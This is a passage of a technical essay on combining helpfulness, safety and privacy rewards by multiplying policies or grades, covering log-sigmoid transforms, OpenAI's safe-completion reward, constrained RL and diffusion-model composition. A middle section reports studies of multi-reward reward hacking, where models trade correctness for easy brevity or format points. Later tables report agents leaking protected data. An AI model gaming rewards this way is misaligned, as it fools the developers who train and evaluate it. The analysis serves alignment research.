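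Two papers from 2026 carry the result over to image generators. A diffusion model draws each denoising step from a bell curve, and a weighted product of bell curves is another bell curve. If model i proposes a step with mean μi and variance σi², the combined step has

1/σ² = Σ wi/σi² and μ = σ² Σ wi μi/σi²,

when the weights sum to one. Models that are more certain about a step therefore have more influence on it.

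In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to a base model and one trained model. They compared the results with models retrained at other values of β, which took about 336 GPU-hours each for SDXL. When they interpolated between the two models, average ratings from three automatic evaluators differed from the retrained models' by less than 0.5 percent. But the ratings vary little with β, so this small difference is less impressive than it sounds. On PickScore, one of the evaluators, the average error was about a quarter of the standard deviation.

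Manujith and colleagues also derive a version for several rewards but do not test it. Their final formula omits the base model's factor, so it is correct only if the weights sum to one. For two rewards with weights of 1 each, the formula needs the base model's factor raised to the power −1. If all the variances are equal, the mean of the combined step is then μ1 + μ2 − μ0.

Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, use the same sampler and prove that it is exactly optimal for the weighted reward under an objective defined separately for each step. Each step is scored by the reward expected if the original model completed the image. In practice the combined model completes it, so the proof does not guarantee the right distribution of finished images.

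The results are nonetheless encouraging. Zhang and colleagues combined two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one trained to produce images that match the prompt and the other to produce attractive images. With equal weights, the reward for matching the prompt rose from 0.22 for the original model to 0.61, and the aesthetic reward rose from −0.15 to 0.26. Averaging the two models' parameters gave only 0.38 and 0.04. Running two models doubled the time per image to about 10 seconds. Two methods that use the reward models during sampling took two to three minutes per image and did no better on the two rewards combined.

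### How one reward pays for another

How easily a high reward for one constraint can make up for a low reward for another depends on what the rewards measure.

The reward models that Wang and colleagues study produce log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that an answer is good. With β = 1, training on such a reward multiplies an answer's base probability by its odds, p/(1 − p). One of their two example answers has chances of 0.9 and 0.9, and the other has 0.45 and 0.99. Each pair of odds multiplies to 81, so the answers' raw rewards have the same sum. Multiplying the two trained policies and dividing out the base policy therefore favors neither answer, whereas multiplying the chances favors the first by 1.8 to 1.

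Odds have no upper limit, and this matters more than the tie. Suppose that the developer of the launch-date assistant trains both policies on log-odds and combines them with weights of 1. At first, the combined policy gives C 66 percent of the probability and A, which leaks the date, only 4 percent. Then the helpfulness judge's estimate that A is helpful rises from 0.95 to 0.9999, while the non-disclosure judge still gives A a 2 percent chance of passing. A's odds of being helpful rise from 19 to 9,999, and the policy now leaks the date 96 percent of the time. If the rewards were log-probabilities, the same change would raise the leak rate only from 12.8 to 13.4 percent.

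A log-probability is never above zero. An answer that certainly meets a constraint therefore gets zero for it, which cannot offset a low reward for another constraint. An answer with a 2 percent chance of keeping the secret gets −3.9 for non-disclosure, so its total is at most −3.9 however helpful it is. With β and all weights equal to 1, the weighted product is the base policy conditioned on meeting every constraint only if the judgments are independent and each reward is the log-probability of meeting its constraint, apart from a constant that can vary with the prompt.

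Several experiments from 2026 show what can go wrong when developers add rewards. The experiments trained one policy on the summed rewards instead of multiplying several trained policies, but by the identity the target is the same. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward added terms for correctness, grounding in sources and cost. Grounding and cost improved, and the agent repeated itself less, but the share of exactly correct answers fell even though the total reward looked healthy throughout. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which the rewards for format and length reached their maximum as accuracy dropped.

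Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain why the easier reward tends to dominate. They trained language models on mathematics problems, with one point for a correct answer and one for a short response. A small model trained on the sum of the two replied only "1" when asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, which is 4. A larger model, Qwen3-4B, solved 22 percent of problems in at least one of four attempts after training on the sum. It solved 58 percent when Li and colleagues gave the point for brevity only to correct answers, and its responses were still 44 percent shorter than after training for correctness alone.

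Their theorem compares two strategies. The easy one always earns the point for brevity, while the hard one tries for correctness and sometimes fails. With probability η, either strategy earns both points. Otherwise, the easy strategy earns one point for certain, and the hard strategy earns one only with probability ρ. The easy strategy's expected advantage is

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (the value of one point),

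which is positive unless η or ρ equals 1. Li and colleagues prove that, in this simplified setting, training converges to the easy strategy even if the policy starts out favoring the hard one. Their analysis leaves out the KL penalty, which would stop the policy from abandoning the hard strategy completely but would not remove the advantage.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

If ordinary rewards are log-odds and a conjunction needs log-probabilities, the developer has to convert one into the other before training. Wang and colleagues derive the conversion from the way reward models learn. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and the standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of preferring answer y to answer y′ is

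σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Only differences between rewards have a meaning here, since adding the same number to every reward for a prompt changes no preference. A reward of 3 therefore says nothing about whether an answer is good. Comparing each answer with the reference answer for its prompt fixes a zero point. The chance that y is good is then σ(r(y) − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's reward. Training on the logarithm,

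u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref),

with β = 1 turns the base policy into the base policy conditioned on being good.

For several constraints, under the same assumption of independent judgments as before, the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good in every respect is

u(y) = Σ log σ(ri(y) − ri_ref).

Wang and colleagues' theorem is that training on this sum targets the logical "and" of the constraints.

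The independence assumption matters more for some answers than for others. If an answer has a 0.9 chance of passing on each count, its chance of passing on both is between 0.8 and 0.9, however the judgments depend on each other. For an answer with chances of 0.45 and 0.99, the joint chance is between 0.44 and 0.45, so the first answer is always more likely to pass on both. But for an answer with chances of 0.5 and 0.5, the joint chance could be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the formula's 0.25 is only a guess unless the judgments are independent.

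The effect of the transformation depends on how an answer's reward compares with the reference. Far above the reference, the transformed reward is nearly flat, so improving the answer further adds little reward. Raising an answer's chance of being good from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies its relative probability by about 10 under the raw reward and by 1.01 under the transformed one. Far below the reference, log σ(z) is almost equal to z, so the transformed sum behaves like the raw sum. If a developer picks references that the policy can hardly ever match, a high score on one reward can therefore still make up for a low score on another.

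A developer can also do the conversion after training, at least in principle. A trained policy's reward is β log(π1(y)/π0(y)) up to a constant, and subtracting the reference answer's value cancels the constant. A developer who has only the raw-reward policies could therefore compute each answer's chance of being good and use those chances to reweight samples from the base policy. The result would be only as accurate as the policies' log-probabilities.

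### The experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues tested the transformation with Anthropic's public preference data, which contains about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each set to train a reward model built on T5-base, a network with 220 million parameters. For the policy, they first fine-tuned PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google language model, on the preferred answers from the helpfulness data. They then trained it by reinforcement learning for 20,000 steps on the combined reward, repeating the process with different KL weights.

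Wang and colleagues compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards. For the transformed sum, they set the helpfulness reference at an estimated 75th percentile of answers from the fine-tuned model they started with. An answer won if a larger evaluator, not used in training, scored it above that model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The win rate is therefore close to a measure of how often answers satisfy both constraints. The starting model would win a quarter of the time if the two qualities were independent, but its more helpful answers tended to be less harmless, so its actual rate was probably lower.

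The transformed sum won more often than the raw sum at every distance from the starting model. It already led when the policy had moved only a little and had little chance to exploit errors in the reward models, and Wang and colleagues attribute this early lead to the logical "and". The lead grew much larger as the policy moved further and the raw sum's results deteriorated. They also sampled up to 191 answers from the starting model and kept the one with the highest combined reward. The transformed sum won there too, which shows that its advantage doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The answers it selected had more balanced rewards, while the raw sum often selected answers that did very well on one constraint and poorly on the other.

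Both parts of the transformation were necessary. In tests on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the theory predicts, because a constant that depends only on the prompt cancels out. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero gave worse results than using the raw reward.

The evidence has two limits. The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share some of their mistakes. Wang and colleagues trained a single policy on the transformed sum, so their experiment supports the choice of target but does not test whether multiplying separately trained policies produces that target.

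### Rival transformations

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* offers an alternative based on the economics of diminishing returns. It leaves helpfulness rewards unchanged, doubles harmlessness rewards below a threshold and replaces those above it with a logarithm. The experiment used the same Anthropic data and Gemma 2B, another small Google model. Excluding ties, a larger model judging the answers preferred the transformed version to a plain sum in 75 percent of comparisons on harmlessness and 52 percent on helpfulness. The combined reward still doesn't require an answer to be both helpful and harmless, because helpfulness has no upper limit and enough of it can offset harm, though this now takes twice as much helpfulness.

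Outside dialogue, *C-MORAL* (2026) trains language models to redesign molecules so that several chemical properties meet their targets at once. Averaging the rewards improved the easy properties while making others worse. Combining them nonlinearly kept every property within safe limits, and passing each property through a sigmoid first raised the strict success rate from 17.1 to 25.1 percent. The log-sigmoid transformation also caps how much any one property can contribute.

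Where the nonlinearity enters training also matters. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined objectives nonlinearly inside the loss function of PPO, the common reinforcement learning algorithm that Wang and colleagues also used, and every variant reduced performance. PPO clips updates to limit their size, but the nonlinear functions stretched some updates and shrank others, so the limit no longer suited them. Wang and colleagues avoid this by transforming the rewards before PPO receives them.

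The log-sigmoid does not help with pass/fail rewards of 1 and 0, like those in Li and colleagues' experiments. It maps the two values to two other values, so the transformed sum is the plain sum stretched and shifted, and the easy reward still dominates. The transform treats a 0 as log-odds, but here it means that the answer failed. Li and colleagues' theorem assumes that meeting one constraint gives a higher reward than meeting neither. This assumption fails when the developer multiplies the two pass/fail rewards instead of adding them.

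## Training on the product of a helpfulness grade and a safety grade

Multiplying pass/fail rewards removes the incentive to meet only the easier constraint, because an answer that fails either test earns nothing. OpenAI applied the same idea to finer grades in safe-completion training, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier models had learned to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse. Safe-completion training judges the answer instead, with the reward

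r = h · s,

where h is a grade for helpfulness and s is a grade for safety.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* illustrates the change with a request for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge remotely. o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, gave the figures when the request looked like an engineering exercise and refused when it opened with "Tell me how". GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the wording was innocent. It pointed the user to fireworks standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

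### How OpenAI assigns the grades

The model first imitates example answers that a reasoning model wrote after consulting OpenAI's safety policy. The examples include direct answers to harmless requests, general answers without operational detail on restricted subjects, and refusals that offer alternatives when even a partial answer would be unsafe.

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, two reward models take the prompt and the final answer as input. The safety model gives 1 to an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 to a severe or definite violation, and a value in between to a minor or borderline one. For illicit behavior, the policy's criterion is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. It allows a broad overview of how car thieves work but not practical instructions.

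The helpfulness model gives a high h to an answer that does well on either direct or indirect help. Direct help does what the user asked. Indirect help serves the user's wider interests, for instance by explaining a refusal clearly or suggesting a safer alternative.

If the reward is the helpfulness grade h times the safety grade s, a bare refusal (h = 0, s = 1) and a dangerous answer (h = 1, s = 0) both earn zero, so training doesn't favor the refusal. Giving credit for indirect help allows a refusal to earn more. One that offers good alternatives might get h = 0.4 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.4, so training would favor it over the dangerous answer.

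The product can also favor partial answers that leave out operational detail. As an invented example, let d be the amount of detail in an answer, from 0 to 1, and let h = d. If s stays at 1 until d = 0.4 and then falls linearly to 0 at d = 0.6, the reward peaks at d = 0.4, the most detailed answer that is still fully safe. But if s falls more gradually, reaching 0 at d = 1, the reward peaks at d = 0.5, where s is 0.83, so the model earns the most reward by breaking the policy slightly.

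Adding the grades would keep the peak at d = 0.4 in both cases. When h = 0.4 and s = 1, a 0.01 gain in helpfulness offsets a 0.025 loss in safety under multiplication, but only a 0.01 loss under addition. Multiplication therefore allows a larger loss of safety for the same gain in helpfulness when answers are safe but not very helpful, so the safety grade has to fall steeply to keep those answers safe.

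### Comparisons with refusal training

OpenAI compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair differed only in their method of safety training. They had the same architecture, pretraining data and general training recipe, which was similar to that of the reasoning model o4-mini. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, which also differ in many other ways.

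Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times. A reasoning model judged whether each answer was safe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts, which could have an innocent or a harmful purpose, and made little difference to safety on other prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which rewards the same indirect help as the training did: a bare refusal scores 1 and an answer offering concrete alternatives scores 3.

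GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts about biological risk, 14.7 percent of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

OpenAI then asked outside reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, without showing them its policy. Three to five reviewers judged each pair.

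| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Controlled pair: judged more helpful | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: rated safe | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged more helpful | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed helpfulness and safety together, which comes closer to testing whether a model is both helpful and safe than either row alone.

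Even the controlled pair of models can't isolate the effect of multiplication, because safe-completion training changed the example answers, the kinds of response they taught and the reward together. OpenAI would have needed a third model, trained the same way but with h + s as the reward, and the paper reports no such model.

OpenAI has kept the general approach. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes that model's safety measures as similar to those of its predecessors. In a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These statements describe behavior and do not establish whether OpenAI still multiplies the two grades.

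### What the product demands of an answer

The product is a strict "and" only when every grade is 0 or 1. Otherwise, halving one grade and doubling the other leaves the product unchanged. Multiplication still penalizes very uneven grades more than addition does. Grades of 1 and 0.1 have a higher sum than grades of 0.5 and 0.5, but a lower product.

A KL penalty further weakens the requirement that an answer be both helpful and safe, because training can raise the probability of a perfect answer relative to one with a zero grade by a factor of only e^(1/β). The log-sigmoid sum has no such limit. The following table shows how often the optimal policy gives each answer in the launch-date example if we use the judges' probabilities as grades.

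| β | A: plan with the date | B: refusal | C: plan for any date | D: vague filler | Joint satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 24% | 10% | 12% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 21% | 18% | 13% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 9% | 62% | 11% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.4% | 97% | 1.5% | 74% |

At β = 1, the reward barely changes the base policy, and the assistant leaks the date more than half the time. At β = 0.1, the joint satisfaction rate is close to 76 percent, the most any policy can achieve with these answers. OpenAI's paper gives no value for β, so the table illustrates the formula rather than GPT-5.

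C gets most of the probability in this example mainly because β is small. Adding the grades instead of multiplying them would also give C 98 percent of the probability at β = 0.1, because C has the highest sum as well as the highest product. Both figures assume that training reaches the optimum, which it may not do if the model never samples an answer like C.

### Grading each answer before averaging

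OpenAI multiplies the grades for each answer, and training maximizes the average product. Multiplying the average grades instead would reward different behavior. Suppose the launch-date assistant alternates between A, the leak, and B, the refusal. Its average helpfulness is 0.50 and its average non-disclosure is about 0.51, so the product of the averages is 0.25, nearly as high as the 0.27 that D earns. But almost none of the assistant's answers meet both constraints, and its average product is only 0.03.

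The difference is the covariance:

E[hs] = E[h] E[s] + Cov(h, s).

The covariance is negative when more helpful answers tend to be less safe. Multiplying the averages leaves out the covariance, which hides the failure the developer wants to prevent.

### Limiting the average violation instead

A developer could also choose one constraint to maximize and set a limit on the other. Safe RLHF, a method that Dai and colleagues published in 2024, maximizes helpfulness subject to a minimum average level of safety. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, write the general problem as

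maximize E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π0), subject to E[g(y)] ≥ b.

Here r is the reward for helpfulness, g measures safety and b is the required average. The usual solution puts a price λ on safety and trains on r + λg, adjusting λ until the policy meets the requirement. Wachi and colleagues prove that the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ πr(y) exp(λg(y)/β),

where πr is the optimal policy for helpfulness alone. The limit therefore leads back to adding rewards, with the requirement determining the weight on safety. In theory, a developer can train for helpfulness first and safety second, or the reverse, and reach the same policy.

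The requirement applies to the average, so it does not forbid any particular answer. In the launch-date example, let r be the helpfulness grade, g the non-disclosure grade and β = 0.1. The optimal policy then depends on the required average as follows.

| Required average for non-disclosure | λ | A: plan with the date | B: refusal | C: plan for any date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 5% | 0.3% | 93% |
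| 0.94 | 0.92 | 1% | 0.4% | 98% |
| 0.97 | 14.7 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

With a requirement of 0.90, the policy leaks in one answer out of twenty, because the leaks make its answers more helpful and it still meets the requirement. With 0.97, it refuses half the time, because the judge gives even C only 0.95 and the average reaches 0.97 only with refusals. Wachi and colleagues note that Safe RLHF often produces harmless but unhelpful answers. A requirement set slightly too high could be one cause, as it is here. The product h · s has no such threshold, but the developer also cannot use it to set a maximum leak rate.

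Wachi and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open-weight assistant, for helpfulness and harmlessness in separate steps, which made it more helpful and more harmless than Safe RLHF did.

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, return to multiplication but add a positive constant to each grade:

(s + a)(h + b) = hs + bs + ah + ab.

The reward is now a mixture of the product and a weighted sum, so a zero on one grade no longer makes the whole reward zero. Training uses pairs of answers, labeled according to which are safe. If both are safe, the label marks the more helpful one as better. If neither is safe, it marks the less helpful one as better, since detailed harmful instructions are worse than vague ones.

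They tested the method on Mistral-7B, an open-weight model. When the model was trained on a plain mixture of helpfulness and safety preferences, only 40 percent of its responses to prompts designed to elicit harm were harmless. Their method raised that to 95 percent, while the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, fell from 14.7 to 13.3. Training on safety preferences alone made 97 percent of responses harmless but cut the AlpacaEval score to 4.3. Beaver, the model that Dai and colleagues trained with Safe RLHF, scored only 1.0 on AlpacaEval, but it started from an older and weaker base model, so the gap is weak evidence about the two objectives.

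### Tension inside the reward models

Each of these methods depends on a helpfulness grader that measures helpfulness and a safety grader that measures safety. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's public preference data, some on the helpfulness comparisons, some on the harmlessness comparisons and some on both.

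The mixed models often did worse than the specialized ones. On average, they passed only 57 percent of the helpfulness tests and 62 percent of the harmlessness tests that at least one specialized model passed. They preserved simple behavior such as refusing offensive requests much better than the ability to detect an answer that only looks helpful.

Tanwar and Atanasova traced part of the conflict to shared neurons. Nearly half of the neurons that they associated with helpfulness or harmlessness served both, although these made up less than 5 percent of all neurons. Copying the shared neurons' activations into a mixed model from a helpfulness model and from a harmlessness model shifted its behavior in opposite directions. They used small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, which did poorly on several tests regardless of training. The percentages may not carry over to the much larger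 graders that laboratories use.

These results favor training separate graders, as a product reward does, but a separately trained grader can still be inaccurate. The harmlessness models had learned to reward refusing, and on harmless questions that sound dangerous they scored the appropriate answer above a refusal only 6 percent of the time. If such a grader supplied the factor s in a product, it would penalize an answer like C, which helps without disclosing anything.

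Graders can also be reliable on one constraint and unreliable on the other. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) asked models to pick the best of several answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, succeeded in 71 percent of the helpfulness tests but only 52 percent of the harmlessness tests.

A single wrong grade can undo the product's effect. In the launch-date example with β = 0.1, suppose the non-disclosure grader gives the plan that leaks the date 0.5 instead of 0.02. The plan's reward rises from 0.02 to 0.475, and the optimal policy leaks the date 41 percent of the time instead of less than 1 percent.

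### Staying useful while withholding private information

Safe-completion training provides only indirect evidence about keeping a secret. Its safety grade measures compliance with OpenAI's content policy, and only about a tenth of the test prompts belonged to the category that includes personal data. Research on contextual integrity is closer to the launch-date problem. In this theory, developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit the context. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness but may not tell the patient's employer.

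*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 936 office tasks involving email, calendars, documents and other applications. An automated check confirmed that the agent could complete each task without disclosing the protected information. The paper reports completion and leaks separately, so the last column below gives the possible range of the joint satisfaction rate.

| Model and agent software | Completed the task | Leaked protected information | Completed without a leak |
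|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 64.6–67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 58.5–63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 44.4–50.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 16.1–20.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 4.6–5.6% |

Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, so these rates are much higher than one should expect in ordinary use. The differences between models are still informative, and completion rates alone would have hidden almost all of them because every model completed nearly every task. The software around the model also mattered. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 45 percent of tasks when it ran on OpenAI's own agent software. Agents protected obvious secrets best, leaking on average 17 percent of credit-card details but 85 percent of personal preferences.

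In conversations between agents that ran on smaller models, *Loose Lips* (2026) found that models that shared more of what the task required also disclosed more of what they should have withheld. None combined high completeness with low leakage. But in Guo and colleagues' tests, agents with similar completion rates leaked at very different rates. The trade-off in *Loose Lips* may therefore reflect those models' limited ability to tell the two kinds of information apart, rather than a conflict in the tasks.

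Training can reduce leaks by making answers less informative, so researchers need to measure both leakage and informativeness. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) counted a response as clean if it neither leaked sensitive information nor omitted something the task needed. They trained small open-weight models with three different rewards and tested them on 200 scenarios chosen because current models tend to leak in them. The results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, an Nvidia model, were as follows.

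| Training | Leaked | Omitted needed information | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| CI-RL, which checks for listed words | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Reward model trained on human judgments | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| AI judge that reads human annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

Training with the learned reward model halved the leak rate but increased omissions. Tamber and colleagues had trained that reward model on people's overall preferences and their labels for leaks, but not their labels for omissions. The AI judge had annotations of both problems, and training with it produced the highest rate of clean responses. They also penalized very short responses, because a model can avoid every leak by writing almost nothing. GPT-5.5, which they tested without extra training, leaked in 23 percent of scenarios, omitted needed information in 18 percent and was clean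 in 63 percent. An instruction to protect privacy raised its clean rate to 71 percent.

*It Takes Two* is the study that comes closest to multiplying a helpfulness policy by a non-disclosure policy during training. *It Takes Two* (2026) uses two copies of the same model as teachers. One reads explanations of why the task needs certain information, and the other reads explanations of why certain information should stay private. The student model, π, learns to stay close to both by minimizing

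λ · KL(π‖πallow) + (1 − λ) · KL(π‖πwithhold),

where λ is now the weight on the first teacher. Writing out the logarithms shows that this equals

KL(π‖πproduct) − log Z, with πproduct = πallow^λ πwithhold^(1 − λ) / Z.

When the teachers are fixed, Z does not depend on the student, so the best student is the weighted product. The method applies this one token at a time, usually with λ = ½.

Training Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on the product raised the share of responses that disclosed no private information from 33 to 82 percent. The share that included everything the task needed fell from 75 to 69 percent, and the share that did both rose from 26 to 57 percent. With CI-RL, whose reward is the fraction of needed items included minus the fraction of private items disclosed, only 27 percent of responses did both. Training on the product achieved a higher joint rate than CI-RL on all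 seven models in the study, by 2 to 30 percentage points. On PrivacyLens, a separate test with agents that use tools, it reduced Qwen3-4B's leak rate from 41 to 32 percent without making the model less helpful.

Most of that advantage over CI-RL does not come from multiplication. The two teachers give feedback on every token and draw on written explanations, while CI-RL gives one reward for a whole response. *It Takes Two* includes a fairer comparison, in which a single teacher receives all the explanations. Training with that teacher gave a joint rate of 54.0 percent on Qwen3-4B and 51.5 percent on a version tuned to follow instructions. Splitting the explanations between two teachers and training on their product raised the rates to 57.3 and 55.3 percent, a gain of 3 to 4 points.

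## What happened when image models were multiplied

*It Takes Two* trained a new model to imitate the product of two teachers. Image researchers usually skip that training and multiply existing models while generating a picture. Their experiments make it easier to see when multiplication works, because checking whether a picture contains both a dog and a red hat is much simpler than checking whether an answer is both helpful and discreet.

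### From noise to a picture

To train a diffusion model, a program mixes each clean picture x0 with random noise z, which it draws from a bell curve separately for each pixel:

x = √(1 − σ²) · x0 + σz.

The noise level σ runs from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise. A neural network receives the noisy picture and the noise level and learns to predict the noise z. To generate a new picture, a sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise.

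The predicted noise also reveals the direction in which likely pictures lie. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, give the relation

∇ log pσ(x) ≈ −(predicted noise) / σ,

where pσ is the distribution of pictures at noise level σ. The left side is the density gradient, which is the direction of change in the pixels that raises the log-density fastest.

Multiplying distributions adds these gradients, and dividing subtracts them. The normalizing constant Z is the same for every picture, so its gradient is zero and the sampler never has to compute Z. For the conditional formula p(x | c1)p(x | c2)/p(x), the sampler adds the gradients for the two constraints and subtracts the gradient of the unconditional model.

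### The early demonstrations

Du, Li and Mordatch multiplied image models in 2020, before diffusion models became the usual choice. They trained a separate energy-based model for each attribute. Each model outputs one number per picture, an unnormalized log-density, so multiplying models means adding their outputs. Energy-based models are hard to train and sample from. Gaudi and colleagues note that these early products already failed when the training data lacked some combinations of attributes.

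Liu, Li and colleagues brought the idea to diffusion models in 2022, using the conditional formula. Text-to-image models often left out part of a prompt that named several things, so Liu, Li and colleagues split the prompt and combined the gradients for its parts. This worked for "A horse" with "A yellow flower field", and for "A blue bird on a tree" with "A red car behind the tree", but failed for "A bird" with "A flower". Bradley and colleagues point out that many of the successful prompts place their subjects in different parts of the picture, either explicitly or because horses usually stand in the foreground with fields behind them.

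### Why adding gradients does not sample the product

Some of the failures came from the sampler. Adding the two models' gradients gives the correct gradient for clean pictures, but nearly all of the sampling happens on noisy ones. There, the sampler needs the gradient of the distribution produced by multiplying the two models' distributions and then adding noise. The sum instead gives the gradient of the distribution produced by adding noise to each and then multiplying. Du and colleagues show that these gradients generally differ.

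In a hypothetical example, one model produces only pictures A and B, equally often, and another produces only B and C, also equally often. Their product should always give B. Place the pictures on a line, with A at 0, C at 1 and B at 10, and add noise with a standard deviation of 1. A and C blur into each other, and the product of the blurred distributions puts 44 percent of its probability around the midpoint between them. If a sampler is in that region at this noise level, it can no longer reach B and ends with a mixture of A and C that neither model would produce.

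The same mismatch explains the earlier example from Soiffer and colleagues, in which the sampler gave the product of two bell curves the wrong variance. Let the curves be centered on zero, with variances of ε and 1/ε and an exponent of ½ each. Multiplying bell curves averages the inverses of their variances, so the true product has variance v with

1/v = ½ · (1/ε) + ½ · ε, or v = 2ε/(1 + ε²).

When noise of variance s is added to a bell curve with variance v, the gradient of the log density is −x/(v + s). The deterministic sampler follows this gradient as s falls, shrinking x in proportion to √(v + s), which is correct for a single model. If it follows the average of two such gradients, the variance shrinks in proportion to √((v1 + s)(v2 + s)). With v1 = ε and v2 = 1/ε, the variance once the noise is gone is √(ε · 1/ε) = 1, whatever the value of ε.

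If ε = 0.01, the true product has a variance of 0.02, and the naive sampler's outputs have a variance 50 times as large. Suppose an output meets the stricter constraint if it lies within two standard deviations of the narrower curve's center. Samples from the true product would meet it 84 percent of the time and the naive sampler's outputs 16 percent, although both models are perfect. As explained earlier, the problem disappears when each model changes only its own pixels.

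### Repairing the sampler with extra steps

Du and colleagues keep the summed gradients but change how the sampler uses them. The product of the noised distributions differs from the distribution you get by adding noise to the product of the originals, but it changes smoothly into the correct product as the noise disappears. A sampler that drew correctly from the product of the noised distributions at every noise level would therefore end with samples from the correct product.

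Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) offers a way to do this. It makes many small random changes to a picture, chosen so that in the long run the pictures follow a target distribution. In the simplest version, Langevin dynamics, each change is

x → x + (δ²/2) · (sum of the gradients) + δ · (fresh noise),

where δ sets the size of the step. The sampler makes several such changes before it lowers the noise level.

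Langevin dynamics is exact only for infinitely small steps. A Metropolis test corrects for larger steps by rejecting some of them, but it has to compare the density before and after each step. An ordinary diffusion model provides only the gradient of the log-density, so Du and colleagues also trained diffusion models that output an unnormalized log-density and differentiate it to get the gradient. These models need twice the memory and computation, and the more elaborate MCMC samplers can take five times as long as the standard one.

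On two-dimensional test distributions, adding Langevin steps to the standard sampler improved the samples, raising their average log-density under the true product from −6.5 to 1.8. The standard sampler reached only −2.9 when given the same amount of computation.

Du and colleagues then trained models on rendered scenes of one to five simple shapes, each labeled with the location of one shape. They could request up to five locations at once by multiplying a model by itself. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found every requested object in the right place.

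| Model and sampler | 1 object | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard sampler | 70.8 | 68.2 | 66.3 | 64.1 | 57.4 |
| Ordinary, MCMC | 79.1 | 76.0 | 73.6 | 71.1 | 62.3 |
| Log-density, standard sampler | 71.0 | 67.1 | 62.5 | 58.1 | 51.0 |
| Log-density, MCMC with Metropolis test | 91.6 | 82.9 | 80.1 | 76.5 | 72.7 |

The top row shows results for the method of Liu, Li and colleagues. MCMC does better in every column. The best sampler gains 22 points with five objects, but it also gains 21 points with one object, where there is nothing to multiply. Much of the improvement must therefore come from sampling each model better. The two-dimensional tests are stronger evidence that MCMC corrects errors caused by multiplying models.

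MCMC also helped when Du and colleagues multiplied an unconditional model of photographs by a classifier's probability that the picture belongs to a requested class. This is the image equivalent of multiplying a base policy by the probability that a judge approves the output. With an ordinary diffusion model, MCMC raised the share of pictures that a classifier assigned to the right class from 19 to 90 percent.

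### Repairing the sampler by reweighting candidates

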